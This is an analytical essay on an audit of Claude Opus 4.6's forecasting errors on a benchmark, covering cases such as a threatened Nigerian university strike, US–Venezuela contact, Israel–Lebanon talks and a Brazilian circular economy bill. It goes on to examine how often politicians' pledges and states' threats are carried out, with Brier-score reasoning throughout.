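Its other reasons for expecting a strike were an ultimatum from the Nigeria Labour Congress, a trade union federation that supported the lecturers, and the government's policy of not paying strikers, which it thought might harden both sides. The reasons it listed against a strike were progress in the talks, Senate mediation, and earlier warning strikes that had ended in partial concessions. It gave these less weight, reasoning that grievances dating from 2009 would not be resolved in weeks, that the remaining ten weeks left many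 opportunities for a strike, and that ASUU's record "strongly favors escalation".

Liptay and colleagues say the agent treated Piwuna's rhetoric as a commitment when it was bargaining leverage, and that Piwuna had expressly left the decision open. The second point slightly overstates the case, because Piwuna said the council would decide *when* to begin, which leaves less open than deciding *whether* to. The conditions in the agent's own notes are better evidence that the decision was open. "No going back" described what a second strike would be like if the union called one. A strictly literal reader would have noticed that condition, but the agent dropped it when drawing its conclusion.

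The phrase was also widely used that week. BusinessDay reported that Piwuna said there would be no going back on the warning strike itself. Two days later, a branch chairman in Ibadan used the same words in Nigerian NewsDirect's *No going back on warning strike* (2025). The union ended that strike early, after ten of its planned fourteen days.

### What the reference forecaster weighed

The reference forecaster gave four reasons to expect de-escalation, and Opus had two of the facts behind them. Both forecasters had information about the progress on five of the seven demands. Opus discounted this progress, with some justification, because the main item, the new agreement, was still under discussion.

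Both forecasters also knew that the Nigeria Labour Congress had given the government four weeks to meet the lecturers' demands. Opus saw this as added pressure towards a strike. The reference forecaster thought it let ASUU wait for the Congress's deadline without losing face. What happened next fit the reference forecaster's interpretation better. ICIR's *ASUU ends two-week warning strike* (2025) reported that the union credited students, parents and the Labour Congress when it suspended the warning strike.

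The reference forecaster also expected a grace period, because ASUU typically gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. Opus never considered this, although it had probably read about an earlier delay. It opened a Punch report on the start of the strike, and a Gentech News story with the same headline, *ASUU rejects FG's proposal, begins two-week strike today, October 13* (2025), quotes Piwuna on what happened in August. The government had asked for three weeks' grace, and the union's leaders had persuaded a reluctant council to grant it. Piwuna complained that the wait had achieved nothing, but it had postponed the strike, and a delay can be enough for a question with a deadline to resolve No.

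Finally, Nigerian universities traditionally close for Christmas, when a strike would disrupt little teaching. If the union first waited a month and then avoided the holidays, it would have about four weeks in which to strike, rather than the ten that Opus thought were plenty.

### From the suspension to the agreement

The latest news the agent found was from 21 October, the day the council convened. The council suspended the strike the next day. The Guardian Nigeria's *ASUU suspends two-week strike* (2025) reports that the two sides had met on 16 and 18 October, and that the council saw significant progress even though the strike had not fully achieved its aims. The union gave the government one month to finish negotiations and reserved the right to resume the strike without further notice.

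After a council meeting on 8 and 9 November, the union complained that the government lacked sincerity and warned of "grievous consequences", according to the Peoples Gazette (2025). As the 21 November deadline approached, an X account using the union's name announced an indefinite strike, and some newspapers repeated the announcement. Liptay and colleagues write that ASUU's national office explicitly denied the rumour. Piwuna's denial is milder in Dubawa's fact-check, *Misleading! ASUU not embarking on nationwide strike* (2025). He said that the union always meets before deciding to strike and had not yet decided, and that the outlets reporting a strike might not be entirely wrong.

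The deadline passed without a settlement or a strike, and the negotiators met again on 24 and 25 November. In October Piwuna had rejected a 25% pay rise as an imposition in an interview, according to Arise News' *Chris Piwuna* (2025). The union later turned down 35%. At the final session the government's team said 40% was the most it could offer, and the union's representatives agreed, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. News Express reported that branch leaders still had to take the council's position to their members before the union could sign. The two sides reached an agreement on 23 December, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as The Guardian Nigeria's *At last, ASUU agrees with FG, accepts 40% pay increase* reports.

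These events fit the view that Piwuna's words were leverage, but he may have meant the threat, and it may have worked. The government raised its offer from 25% to 40% while the union kept the possibility of a strike open. In late November, the deadline had passed with no deal signed, and a strike was still quite possible.

### How much of the 72% came from the rhetoric

Opus also cited a real precedent. ASUU began a one-month warning strike on 14 February 2022, according to AIT's *ASUU meets as one month warning strike ends* (2022). Newsfront Online (2022) reported that twelve weeks later the union was still calling it a warning strike and saying it would decide what to do when the strike expired, much as Piwuna would say in 2025. In late August the council extended the strike for the fourth time, the Peoples Gazette reported in *ASUU extends strike as deal with Buhari regime falls through*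 (2022). The strike lasted about eight months.

Opus did not mention a problem with this precedent. In 2022 the union kept one strike going by extending it, but the question excluded any strike that began before 15 October and continued into the window. If ASUU had extended its warning strike month after month, as it did in 2022, the question might well have resolved No even with every federal university shut.

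Two other warning strikes in the preceding decade help test the claim that they usually escalate. In March 2020, ASUU followed a two-week warning strike with an indefinite one that lasted until December. In November 2016, it ended a one-week warning strike and did not strike nationally again until the following August. The 2022 warning strike continued through extensions. If that counts as escalation, two of the three warning strikes before 2025 escalated, close to Opus's 72%. Under the question's strict rules, only the 2020 case counts, because it led promptly to a newly declared strike. That gives one in three, close to the reference forecaster's 30%. Three cases are too few to settle on either figure, but they show that an agent could have reached roughly 70% from the union's record without Piwuna's statements.

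The branch votes pointed the same way as the speech and were better evidence. In 2022 a source on the council told The Conclave that it "has to depend on the result of the congresses", the meetings at which branches vote. But in October 2025 many branches voted to continue a strike and the council suspended it anyway. Onyekpe (2025) wrote in *The Reasonableness in the Suspension of ASUU's Two-Week Warning Strike* that many members were upset because the union had not won its core demands. A forecaster who knew of the votes on 21 October could reasonably have gone above 30%.

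The reference forecaster's 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and Opus's 72% means odds of 18 to 7, six times as high. Piwuna's line would account for the whole gap only if a union that was about to strike were six times as likely to say it as one that was not. The line is much weaker evidence than that, because officials were applying the same phrase to a strike they soon abandoned. If the line merely doubled the odds in Opus's forecast, Opus would have said 56% without it, still nearly twice the reference forecaster's figure.

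The rhetoric therefore probably explains less than half of the error. This is uncertain because a written rationale is an imperfect guide to what produced the number. Deleting the quotation from the saved pages and running the agent again would test this directly, but Liptay and colleagues don't report doing so.

Another mistake may have hurt Opus's forecast as much. Opus expected a strike partly because a dispute dating from 2009 could not be fully resolved in a few weeks. But ASUU's members could stay at work without a full resolution, so the age of the dispute was of little help in predicting whether a strike would start in a particular ten weeks. The 2009 agreement had been due for review in 2012, as the union recalled in a statement carried by the National Universities Commission, and lecturers had worked through most of the years since with the matter unsettled. Even the 2022 strike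 ended without the government meeting the demands to the union's satisfaction, after courts had ordered the lecturers back, the Council on Foreign Relations noted.

Disbelieving ASUU on principle would not have helped either. In September 2025 the union threatened a warning strike, and two weeks later it held one, at the risk of its members' pay. A year earlier it had prepared a 21-day strike notice (Isamotu, 2024, *ASUU plans fresh nationwide strike, gives FG 21-day notice*), but no national strike followed until October 2025.

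The government's response at the deadline may be a better guide to whether a strike will happen than the wording of the threat. In September 2026 ultimatums of the same length expired in two states. In Lagos the deadline passed without talks, and lecturers at three state universities began an indefinite strike, according to Premium Times' *Nigeria: ASUU Declares Indefinite Strike At Three Lagos Universities* (2026). In Taraba the state government asked for two more weeks, and ASUU's national leadership told the branch to accept, although this was the branch's second ultimatum, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria: ASUU Gives Taraba Govt 14 More Days to Avert Strike* (2026). On this evidence, the meetings of 16 and 18 October 2025 pointed to a pause, and Opus knew talks were under way. This cue can fail, though. The government had also made an offer on 10 October, but the union rejected it and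 went on strike three days later.

ASUU has since made another threat, which again raises the question of whether it will strike. On 1 December 2026, Dike (2026) reported in *ASUU issues FG 14-day ultimatum over non-implementation of outstanding demands* that the union had given the federal government another 14 days, this time to carry out the 2025 agreement in full or face an indefinite strike.

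## Two declared breaks in diplomacy: Venezuela and Lebanon

In the Nigerian case, Opus 4.6 predicted a strike that did not happen. On two other questions, it predicted that nothing would happen, because the news reported that talks had ended. It gave a 10% chance that the governments of Donald Trump and Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president, would confirm direct contact by 31 December 2025, and a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct negotiations by the same date. FutureSearch resolved both questions Yes.

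### Trump's order to stop contact with Venezuela

Until October 2025, Trump's envoy Richard Grenell spoke to Venezuelan officials every few days, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Halts Venezuela Talks as US Considers Cartel Targets on Land* (2025). FutureSearch writes that Trump "publicly cut off" this outreach on 6 October, but news reports from the time describe a private order. *Trump calls off diplomatic outreach to Venezuela, US official says* (Shalal and Ward, 2025) reports that Trump told Grenell during an Oval Office meeting on 2 October to stop the outreach, and that an unnamed official disclosed the order on 6 October.

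A private order is better evidence of what a leader intends than a speech aimed at the other side, so Opus had reason to take this one seriously. But the order covered less than Opus assumed. Trump had told one envoy to stop pursuing a deal and had not ruled out speaking to Maduro himself.

Opus gave a 10% probability of Yes. Its rationale mentioned Trump's history of abrupt reversals but still treated the order as close to decisive, because a Yes would require "a dramatic reversal of Trump's explicit October 6 decision". Needing a reversal is a smaller obstacle when the leader often changes course.

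On 17 November Trump said he was willing to talk to Maduro, and Maduro soon said he was open to meeting face to face (Fatimah, 2025, *Trump expresses openness to talks with Venezuela's Maduro*). Four sources told Reuters that the two spoke by phone on 21 November (*Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader*, 2025). The call lasted less than 15 minutes, according to the fuller version of the story at Baird Maritime. Maduro offered to leave Venezuela if he and his family received a full amnesty, an end to US sanctions and an end to his case at the International Criminal Court. Trump rejected most of his requests and gave him a week to leave.

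Trump confirmed the call on 30 November (Reuters, *Trump confirms conversation with Venezuela's Maduro*), and Maduro confirmed it three days later (Reuters, *Venezuela’s Maduro says call with Trump was ‘respectful and cordial’*, 2025).

The call was hardly the dramatic reversal that FutureSearch says it was. Trump used it to deliver an ultimatum, and the hard line continued. By 9 January 2026 the United States had attacked Venezuela and Trump was calling off a second wave of strikes, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Cancels Second Venezuela Attack; Fifth Tanker Seized* (2026). Opus was right to doubt that a settlement was near, but it wrongly treated contact as if it required one. A government threatening force has an obvious reason to contact its opponent, if only to state its terms.

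### The "collapsed" initiative in Lebanon

The Lebanese forecast depended on an interview with Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament, in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat on 20 October 2025. Berri said that Israel had rejected an American proposal for negotiations, to which Lebanon had responded favourably. Under the proposal, Israel would have halted its military operations for two months while talks began. It would then have withdrawn from the Lebanese territory it occupied, and the two countries would have begun marking out their border. Naharnet's *Berri*, a short English report of the interview, uses the word "collapsed". According to FutureSearch, Opus read the collapse as final.

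Berri also said the remaining route was the committee that oversaw the November 2024 ceasefire between Israel and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. The committee would now meet every two weeks instead of sporadically. Asked about the outlook, he said he was half pessimistic and half optimistic.

Opus's rationale cited a stronger clue, an article about the White House envoy Steve Witkoff headlined "Witkoff Pushes Lebanon Towards Direct Talks with Israel". FutureSearch says the article described exactly the format that the talks later took. Israeli and Lebanese officers were already meeting under the UN peacekeeping force's auspices, so the two governments could start direct talks by adding civilians to those meetings.

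On 3 December, Lebanon and Israel each sent a civilian to the previously military-only truce monitoring committee, as Oelofse (2025) reported in *Lebanon, Israel hold direct truce monitoring talks*. Lebanon sent Simon Karam, a former ambassador to Washington, and Israel sent Uri Resnick of its National Security Council. FDD's *As Tensions With Hezbollah Rise, Lebanese and Israeli Officials Hold Direct Talks* (2025) calls the meeting the first direct talks between the two states since 1983.

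Both governments had something to gain. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, judged that Lebanon wanted to deter further Israeli escalation by reassuring Israel and the United States that it would move ahead with disarming Hezbollah. Israel wanted to look open to negotiation, under pressure from Washington and from its own war-weary public. Lebanon's motive, at least, was already visible in October, when the US envoy Tom Barrack warned publicly, on the day of Berri's interview, that Israel might act alone if Lebanon kept hesitating over Hezbollah.

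Berri had also made a similar statement before. On 2 November 2024 he told the same newspaper that an American ceasefire initiative had failed, according to Shafaq News' *Lebanese Parliament Speaker* (2024). The ceasefire took effect later that month. One precedent cannot give a base rate, but a forecaster who searched for Berri's earlier statements might have found it.

FutureSearch seems to overstate its case when it says that Berri's declaration was obviously a negotiating tactic, even without hindsight. Berri may have wanted Washington to notice that Lebanon had said yes and Israel no, but his statement, though narrow, was also accurate. The proposal he described did fail, and Israel was still attacking Hezbollah when the civilians met in December. Opus mistakenly read a remark about one proposal as ruling out direct talks of any kind, much as it had read an order to one envoy as a ban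 on all contact. Closer attention to the literal words would have improved both forecasts.

### Why a negotiator might break off talks

A negotiator who wants a deal can still gain by walking out. Suppose the other side's current offer is worth 60 to her. She thinks that if she leaves, there is a 40% chance that the other side will come back with an offer worth 80. If it does not, she can return and accept the 60. The delay costs her 5 either way. Walking out is then worth

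0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 − 5 = 63,

which beats accepting 60 now. With these numbers, leaving pays whenever the chance of a better offer is above 25%.

The result depends on the old offer remaining available. Suppose that when the other side doesn't improve the offer, it withdraws it half the time, leaving her with nothing. Walking out is then worth only 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 − 5 = 45. A negotiator who leaves under those conditions is giving something up, so her departure is much better evidence that she doesn't want the deal. A forecaster who reads that talks have ended should therefore find out whether the last offer is still available and how hard it would be to restart talks.

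Kurmanaev, Barnes and Turkewitz reported that Venezuelan officials had offered the United States a dominant stake in the country's oil and other mineral wealth. The offer stood while Washington gathered warships in the Caribbean and began blowing up boats. On 17 October Trump said of Maduro, "He has offered everything", according to the Miami Herald. Trump therefore risked little by recalling Grenell, and could resume contact with a phone call.

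The United States also wanted Maduro to leave office, which Venezuela had not yet conceded. According to Latin America Reports' *US ends diplomatic outreach to Venezuela amid fears of military escalation* (2025), the New York Times attributed Trump's frustration partly to Maduro's refusal to step down voluntarily. By mid-October Venezuelan officials had floated a transition in which Maduro would eventually leave, and on the November call he offered to go, with conditions. A walkout can produce concessions like these, although the warships and strikes probably contributed more than Grenell's silence.

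Trump may have lost patience, or sided with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had been competing with Grenell for control of the policy and favoured a harder line. In either case, he may not have intended the break as a tactic. For this question, his motive mattered less than how easily he could change his mind.

### What the two forecasts cost

If an event happens, a 10% forecast has a Brier score of (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81, and a 3% forecast has a score of (1 − 0.03)² = 0.94. The table compares these with a 30% forecast, which is close to the benchmark's overall share of Yes outcomes.

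| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Opus on Lebanon) | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| 10% (Opus on Venezuela) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Forecasting 30% would have lowered Opus's Brier score (lower is better) by 0.32 on Venezuela and 0.45 on Lebanon. If neither event had happened, it would have raised the scores by 0.08 and 0.09. On average, 30% therefore scores better than Opus's 10% if the true chance of contact with Venezuela was above 20%, and better than its 3% if the true chance of Israeli-Lebanese talks was above 16.5%.

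The Lebanon forecast accounts for less than 0.001 of Opus's average score of 0.131 across the benchmark's 1,417 questions, although FutureSearch says it "really hurt" the score. A forecast of 30% would have improved the average by about 0.0003.

It is harder to say what a good forecaster would have answered in October. FutureSearch included the reference forecaster's probabilities in its public dataset, but its article on these cases doesn't quote them, whereas the paper did for the Nigerian strike. There is also no human forecast to compare. A similar question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *When will the US president and Nicolás Maduro next hold a virtual* (2025), opened only on 18 November, the day after Trump said he was willing to talk.

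### In defence of the agent

FutureSearch picked these two questions after the outcomes were known, so they cannot show that Opus was miscalibrated. One in ten of the events that a perfectly calibrated agent gives a 10% chance will happen. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.3%, but that calculation applies only to a pair of questions picked before the outcomes were known.

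Like Opus, the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor took the break with Venezuela seriously. Its note *U.S., Venezuela* (2025) treated the end of talks as a sign that military action was becoming more likely, and military action followed. The question also required a government to confirm the contact. Trump took nine days to confirm the November call, and a more secretive pair of leaders might have said nothing until January.

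On Lebanon, the historical record supported Opus's low forecast. If the two states had held no direct talks since 1983, about 200 eleven-week periods had passed without any, and a forecaster using only that record would have put the chance of talks below 1%. The record was a poor guide by October, when officers from both armies were meeting regularly and Washington was pushing for more, but it could explain a low forecast even if Berri's words had no influence on it.

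The December meeting also may not have been the start of direct negotiations. The US embassy described it as a session of the ceasefire committee, according to Middle East Eye. *A Mechanism of Coercion* (Young, 2026) reports that the committee's talks had stalled by January. On 9 April 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had told his cabinet to open direct negotiations with Lebanon as soon as possible, according to Axios' *Netanyahu announces negotiations with Lebanon after U.S. pressure* (2026). Five days later the two countries' ambassadors met in Washington, and the State Department said both sides had agreed to "launch direct negotiations", according to Chatham House's *Lebanon–Israel talks must be given a chance* (2026). If direct negotiations began only in April, Opus's 3% would have scored almost perfectly. However, Liptay and colleagues removed questions with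 ambiguous criteria from the benchmark, so the full criteria may settle the point.

These arguments support Opus's 10% forecast for Venezuela better than its 3% forecast for Lebanon. In the Lebanon case, Opus had been given an article describing how direct talks could come about, yet it still put their probability at only 3%. The main criticism of the Venezuela forecast is that Opus gave too little weight to Trump's record of reversals.

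An agent that raised its forecast after every declared break could easily do worse. FutureSearch reports that on its newer benchmark, BTF-3, Claude Opus 5's widest leads over other models came mostly from being rightly sceptical that events would happen by a deadline. To find out whether Opus 4.6 is too sceptical about broken-off talks, researchers could start with as few as twenty such cases. The chance of contact resuming in time in five or more of them would be about 4% if the true rate of resumption were 10%, and about 76% if it were 30%.

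## When the motive goes unstated: Brazil's circular economy bill and two US cases

The Nigerian, Venezuelan and Lebanese forecasts all depended on something a leader had said. In the audit's other kind of error about leaders, the agent overlooks a reason to act that no leader has announced. The main example involves a Brazilian bill to promote a circular economy, which reuses materials instead of throwing them away. The Senate passed the bill in March 2024. By October 2025 the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, had repeatedly put it on the agenda without voting on it.

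The forecasting question was whether the house would approve the bill between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Opus 4.6 gave 30% in one run and 35% in another, and the reference forecaster gave 70%. The house approved the bill on 29 October, so Opus's Brier scores were 0.49 and 0.42, and the reference forecaster's was 0.09.

Liptay and colleagues attribute the vote to its timing. Brazil opened COP30, the UN climate summit, in the Amazonian city of Belém twelve days later, and President Lula's government wanted environmental legislation to show its guests. The reference forecaster had called the summit "an exceptionally strong political catalyst", but Opus's first rationale did not mention it.

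### Seventeen searches about procedure

In that first run, Opus researched the bill's status but not why anyone might want it passed that month. Most of its 17 searches combined the bill's name or number with the Portuguese words for "plenary", "vote" or "approved", and none mentioned the summit or the climate. Four of its seven page visits were to official records of the bill's progress, two for each version of the bill.

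The records gave it good reason for pessimism. On 7 and 8 October the house had again run out of time before reaching the bill. This had also happened in May, according to *Agenda da Câmara 05 de maio a 09 de maio* (2025), in which the FPA, the farm caucus in Congress, advised its members to oppose the bill.

A simple rule shows how much pessimism this history justifies by itself. Suppose an event has a constant but unknown chance of happening each month, and the forecaster starts out treating every possible rate as equally likely. After T months without the event, the chance that it happens in the next t months is

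t / (T + t).

According to Opus's rationale, the bill had held urgent status since November 2024. It had gone about 11 months without a vote and had two and a half months left, so the rule gives 2.5 / 13.5, or 19%. Opus's forecast was already higher. Going from 19% to 70% multiplies the odds by about ten, which a forecaster can justify only by believing that the next ten weeks would be very different from the previous 11 months. An approaching summit is one reason to believe that, and Opus had found another but made little use of it.

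### The September agreement

Opus read an article from 11 September in which industry groups called the text before the house, which had more than 100 articles and allowed fines of up to 4% of a company's gross revenue, a "legislative monster". It also read that on 24 September the government, the opposition and several industries had reached a "historic" agreement. The house had attached the Senate's bill to one from 2012, and those involved now wanted the Senate's bill detached and voted on separately. Industry had preferred the Senate's version all along, so the agreement resolved its complaint.

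Opus nevertheless listed the complaint among the "significant obstacles", as if it still stood. It was also doubtful because the house had not yet detached the bill. But the question would resolve Yes if the house approved either the combined bill or the Senate's bill alone, so the parties did not need to settle whether to detach it.

Liptay and colleagues criticise Opus for giving the older complaint so much weight. They do not mention that the agreement was never carried out in the form Opus had read about. The house voted on the combined bill after all. Câmara dos Deputados' *Sumário da Sessão nº 236.2025* (2025), the official summary of the sitting, describes a different deal. José Guimarães, of Lula's Workers' Party, asked the Brazilian Socialist Party to drop its attempt to return to the Senate's text, because the attempt would endanger an understanding between government and opposition.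 Rodrigo Rollemberg, a Socialist deputy, refused, objecting that recent changes had freed agribusiness from obligations. Those changes may explain how a bill that the farm caucus opposed in May could pass in October.

The vote could have been delayed again even on the day it took place. Opponents moved to take the bill off the agenda, then to postpone the debate, then to postpone the vote. Deputies complained that they had not seen the latest report on the bill, and one counted three versions in a single day. Opus was therefore right that the September agreement had settled little, but it wrongly inferred that the bill would stay stuck. Both sides were still making concessions to get it through.

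### Whose incentive was it?

The summit gave Lula's government a reason to want the bill, but the deputies had to pass it. *Brazil's Congress passes devastation bill* reports that in July, less than four months before COP30, the same house had approved a law that weakened environmental licensing. An agent that assumed a host country's legislature would favor environmental protection before a climate summit would have been wrong about that vote.

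A forecaster can use the summit as evidence about this vote only if something links the summit to the deputies. Liptay and colleagues point to a document on the "urgent legacy" that legislators should leave for COP30, which Congress's environmental caucus had given to the office of the house's president and which listed the circular economy bill as a priority. The official summary of the sitting on 29 October gives a further sign of a link, recording that Maria do Rosário, another Workers' Party deputy, stressed the importance of a different environmental bill, on the silting of rivers, coming up on the eve of the summit.

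"Unstated" is also a slightly misleading description of the motive, because it was written down in the caucus's document, which had been delivered to the office that controlled the agenda. But it was missing from the bill's procedural records, where Opus was searching.

FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* makes a stronger claim, that the government could not arrive at its own summit without this legislation. The government did arrive without it, since the lower house's approval did not make the bill law and the text still had to return to the Senate. The Senate's presidency did not send it to three committees until 8 May 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1874, de 2022 (Substitutivo da Câmara dos Deputados)* (2026).

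This delay is consistent with the COP30 explanation, since a government that mainly wanted something to announce in Belém could settle for a vote in one house and then lose interest. It is also consistent with the summit having mattered less than FutureSearch thinks. Either way, a forecaster has to work out which action would satisfy an incentive before relying on it. If the question had asked whether the bill would become law by 31 December, the answer would have been No, and an agent that gave 70% because of the summit would have scored worse than one that gave 30%.

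### The run that found the summit

Poor search terms don't fully explain Opus's failure. In its second run, one broader search turned up COP30, and the agent recognised that Brazil would want a success to take to the summit, according to FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit*. It still forecast 35%, and Liptay and colleagues say it gave the summit much less weight than the bill's record of delays.

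The second forecast narrowed the 40-percentage-point gap between the first run and the reference forecaster by only five points, and even that change may have had nothing to do with the summit. In Liptay and colleagues' repeated runs on hard questions, Opus's forecasts typically had a standard deviation of about eight points, so two runs that had read the same pages could easily differ by five.

So better searching would not have been enough. Opus also needed to give the motive more weight than the history, and it did not do so the one time it had information on both.

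That makes the second run look like another error in the audit, in which the agent relies on a past pattern after its cause has changed. FutureSearch gives an Argentine example that involves no hidden motive. The peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and Opus gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. Its rationale mentioned a midterm election six days away in which the incumbent was leading, and an incumbent win would normally strengthen the currency. The peso rose by about 10% the day after the election and finished the year down about 5%. As in the second Brazilian run, Opus had information about a scheduled event that could break the pattern but still forecast that the pattern would continue.

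If this diagnosis is right, Opus overlooked a motive only in the first Brazilian run. Researchers could test this by giving one set of runs a page about COP30 and comparing the forecasts with those from a set without it. If the forecasts barely differed, the problem would be how Opus weighs incentives rather than whether it identifies them.

### Road-safety grants and a law against masks

FutureSearch adds two American cases. In one, Opus had to forecast whether the US Department of Transportation would announce the 2025 awards under Safe Streets for All, a road-safety grant programme, by the end of the year. Opus had read reports from advocacy groups that the department was processing safety grants at about a tenth of its speed under President Biden, and gave a 25% chance. On 23 December, by FutureSearch's account, the department announced $982 million for 521 communities, in a press release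 crediting "Trump's Transportation Secretary".

FutureSearch argues that Opus thought the department was unable to release the grants when it was actually unwilling to. According to FutureSearch, the department had a strong incentive to hold the grants back, rebrand the programme and make one large announcement in Trump's name at the end of the year.

This is the weakest of the three cases because the motive could have explained almost any outcome. If the department had announced nothing, an analyst could just as easily have said that it had a motive to withhold funding from a programme it inherited from Biden. The headline doesn't settle the matter either, because a department that had merely finished late would also have credited its own leaders.

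The slow processing had several possible explanations, and Opus needed to assign a probability to each. Suppose a department planning a big announcement had a 90% chance of making it by 31 December, and an overwhelmed or hostile department had a 10% chance. With a probability of x that the department was planning an announcement, the forecast would be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x). Opus's forecast of 25% implies an x of about 19%. That may be too low, but nothing FutureSearch cites from before the announcement shows that it is.

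Opus could have raised its forecast without guessing at anyone's motives. The question required only an announcement, and a department can name the winners of a grant long before it pays them. If the advocates were measuring how fast money went out, their figure was a poor guide to when the department would announce the next winners.

The other American question concerned SB 627, a California law due to take effect on 1 January 2026 that made it a misdemeanour for federal officers to wear masks during operations in the state. The question was whether the US Justice Department would file a pre-enforcement challenge by 31 December, meaning a lawsuit to block the law before California could charge anyone under it. Opus gave 25% here too, on the reasoning that the federal government might well tell its officers to keep wearing masks and claim immunity in court if the state prosecuted them.

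FutureSearch objects that this plan would have left every masked officer open to prosecution from 1 January. A lawsuit filed that month could still have succeeded, but the officers would have been at risk in the meantime. Courts also need time to consider a request to suspend a law, so a department that wanted protection by 1 January had to file some weeks earlier. Opus wrongly took the start date to mean that the government could wait.

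This motive is easier to accept than the one in the grants case, because a forecaster could have worked it out in October from the text of the law and its start date. The motive still did not make a lawsuit certain. The administration might have doubted that California would arrest federal officers, or preferred to fight over a specific arrest. But Opus gave a lawsuit a 25% chance, which implies that the government was three times as likely to risk an arrest as to sue beforehand.

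FutureSearch is the source for both US outcomes. It gives the date, the amount and the department's headline for the grants. It presents the California forecast as a miss, which implies that the department sued in time, but it gives no filing date.

### Who saw the motive beforehand

As a guard against hindsight, it matters whether any forecaster named the motive before the outcome. FutureSearch reports such a forecaster only for Brazil.

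| Opus 4.6's forecast | Probability | Brier score | Who named the motive beforehand, in FutureSearch's published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, first run | 30% | 0.49 | The reference forecaster |
| Brazil, second run | 35% | 0.42 | The reference forecaster and Opus itself |
| Road-safety grants | 25% | 0.56 | Nobody |
| California mask law | 25% | 0.56 | Nobody |

Outsiders can find the missing information for the US cases in FutureSearch's public dataset, which also contains the reference forecaster's written reasoning. If the reference forecaster also gave about 25% on the grants and never mentioned a year-end announcement, there would be little reason to call Opus's forecast an error.

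The probabilities in the table are all close to the benchmark's overall share of Yes outcomes. On Venezuela, Lebanon and Nigeria, Opus took a leader's words as strong evidence and moved far from that share. On Brazil and the United States, it gave roughly the probabilities that a forecaster who knew nothing about the questions would give. This kind of error is penalized less, and the four scores in the table average 0.51, well below those for Venezuela and Lebanon.

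Opus would have done better in Brazil by reading a politician more literally. FutureSearch attributes that failure to missing what politicians leave out, and calls it the opposite of the failure that comes from believing what they say. But Finance Minister Fernando Haddad had called the bill a government priority, and Opus noted this but gave it little weight. The statement alone deserved little weight, because ministers call many bills priorities and risk nothing by doing so. Considering incentives should have made Opus trust Haddad more, since the summit suggested that he meant it, and trust the Nigerian union president less, since he might not have meant what he said when his union wanted a better offer.

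All three questions about unstated motives also resolved Yes after Opus had leaned towards No. An agent that is slow to predict change would produce the same results even if it had no particular trouble recognising motives. One way to tell the two explanations apart would be to ask questions where a hidden incentive favours delay, such as whether a minister will publish a promised report that is likely to embarrass the government. An agent that misses motives should predict publication too often, while one that is only slow to predict change should do well.

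## How often politicians and executives do what they announce

An agent that takes leaders' announcements literally can still forecast well if leaders usually do what they announce. The audit's cases cannot show whether they do, because FutureSearch picked them from forecasts that had gone wrong. Researchers have counted how often several kinds of announcement come true, and the rates range from about a quarter to almost nine in ten.

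How high does the rate have to be before literal reading pays? Suppose a literal reader gives every announcement a 90% chance, and speakers follow through on a share q of them. The reader's expected Brier score is

q(0.1)² + (1 − q)(0.9)² = 0.81 − 0.80q.

A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. One who takes speakers literally does better only if they follow through more than 70% of the time. Beating 0.25 is a low standard, because a forecaster who knew the true rate and gave it every time would do at least as well as either of these two.

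### Promises to voters

Politicians keep more of their election promises than most people think. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. Parties that won office kept a clear majority of their pledges at least partly. In the United States, the president's party kept over 60%.

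In a 2016 draft based on a slightly smaller sample, Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed the party to one specific action or outcome that a researcher could later check. The words "we support" were firm enough if the party backed the action without reservation, but "we support fair treatment for all" did not count because nobody could test it. By this definition, governing parties at least partly kept 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59%.

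That average includes 755 promises to leave something as it was, and parties kept 89% of those. They kept 56% of the promises to change something.

How many pledges a party kept depended in large part on whether it had the power to act. British governments, all of them single-party majorities, at least partly kept 86% of their pledges. Sweden's single-party minority governments kept 87%, and its majority coalition kept 68%. Across the 12 countries, a party in a majority coalition had about a third of the odds of keeping a given pledge that a party governing alone with a majority had. Parties were also more likely to keep pledges when the economy was growing.

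Parties do not seem to promise less when they expect obstacles. Thomson and colleagues point out that Republican platforms regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. Such a pledge can reassure important supporters. In countries with coalition governments, a promise to voters can also be partly a bargaining move, because it gives the party something to trade away.

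A forecaster who started from 59% on a typical benchmark question would still go badly wrong. "At least partly" is a generous standard, and most forecasting questions resolve on exact criteria. The governments also had years to act. If a party keeps 59% of its pledges over a four-year term, and fulfilment is equally likely at any time, the chance that it fulfils a particular pledge in a given 11 weeks is

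1 − 0.41^(11/208) ≈ 5%.

Governments don't spread their work evenly over time, and a bill already on the agenda has a better chance of passing soon than one that nobody has drafted. But an agent that treats a sincere promise as a forecast for this quarter gets the timing wrong, even if it is right that the politician means to keep it.

Some promised policies might have happened even without the promise. In Germany, even opposition parties saw 45% of their pledges at least partly fulfilled. Sometimes a governing party had promised the same thing, and sometimes any government would have done it. A forecaster who learns that a party has promised something should therefore raise the probability that it will happen by less than the fulfilment rate suggests.

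### Threats that the other side can buy off

Threats differ from pledges because, as in the strike example, a speaker has no need to carry out a threat that works.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of territory, and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 cases (41%). If no challenger attacked a state that had complied, challengers could have carried out at most 59% of these threats, even if they meant every one.

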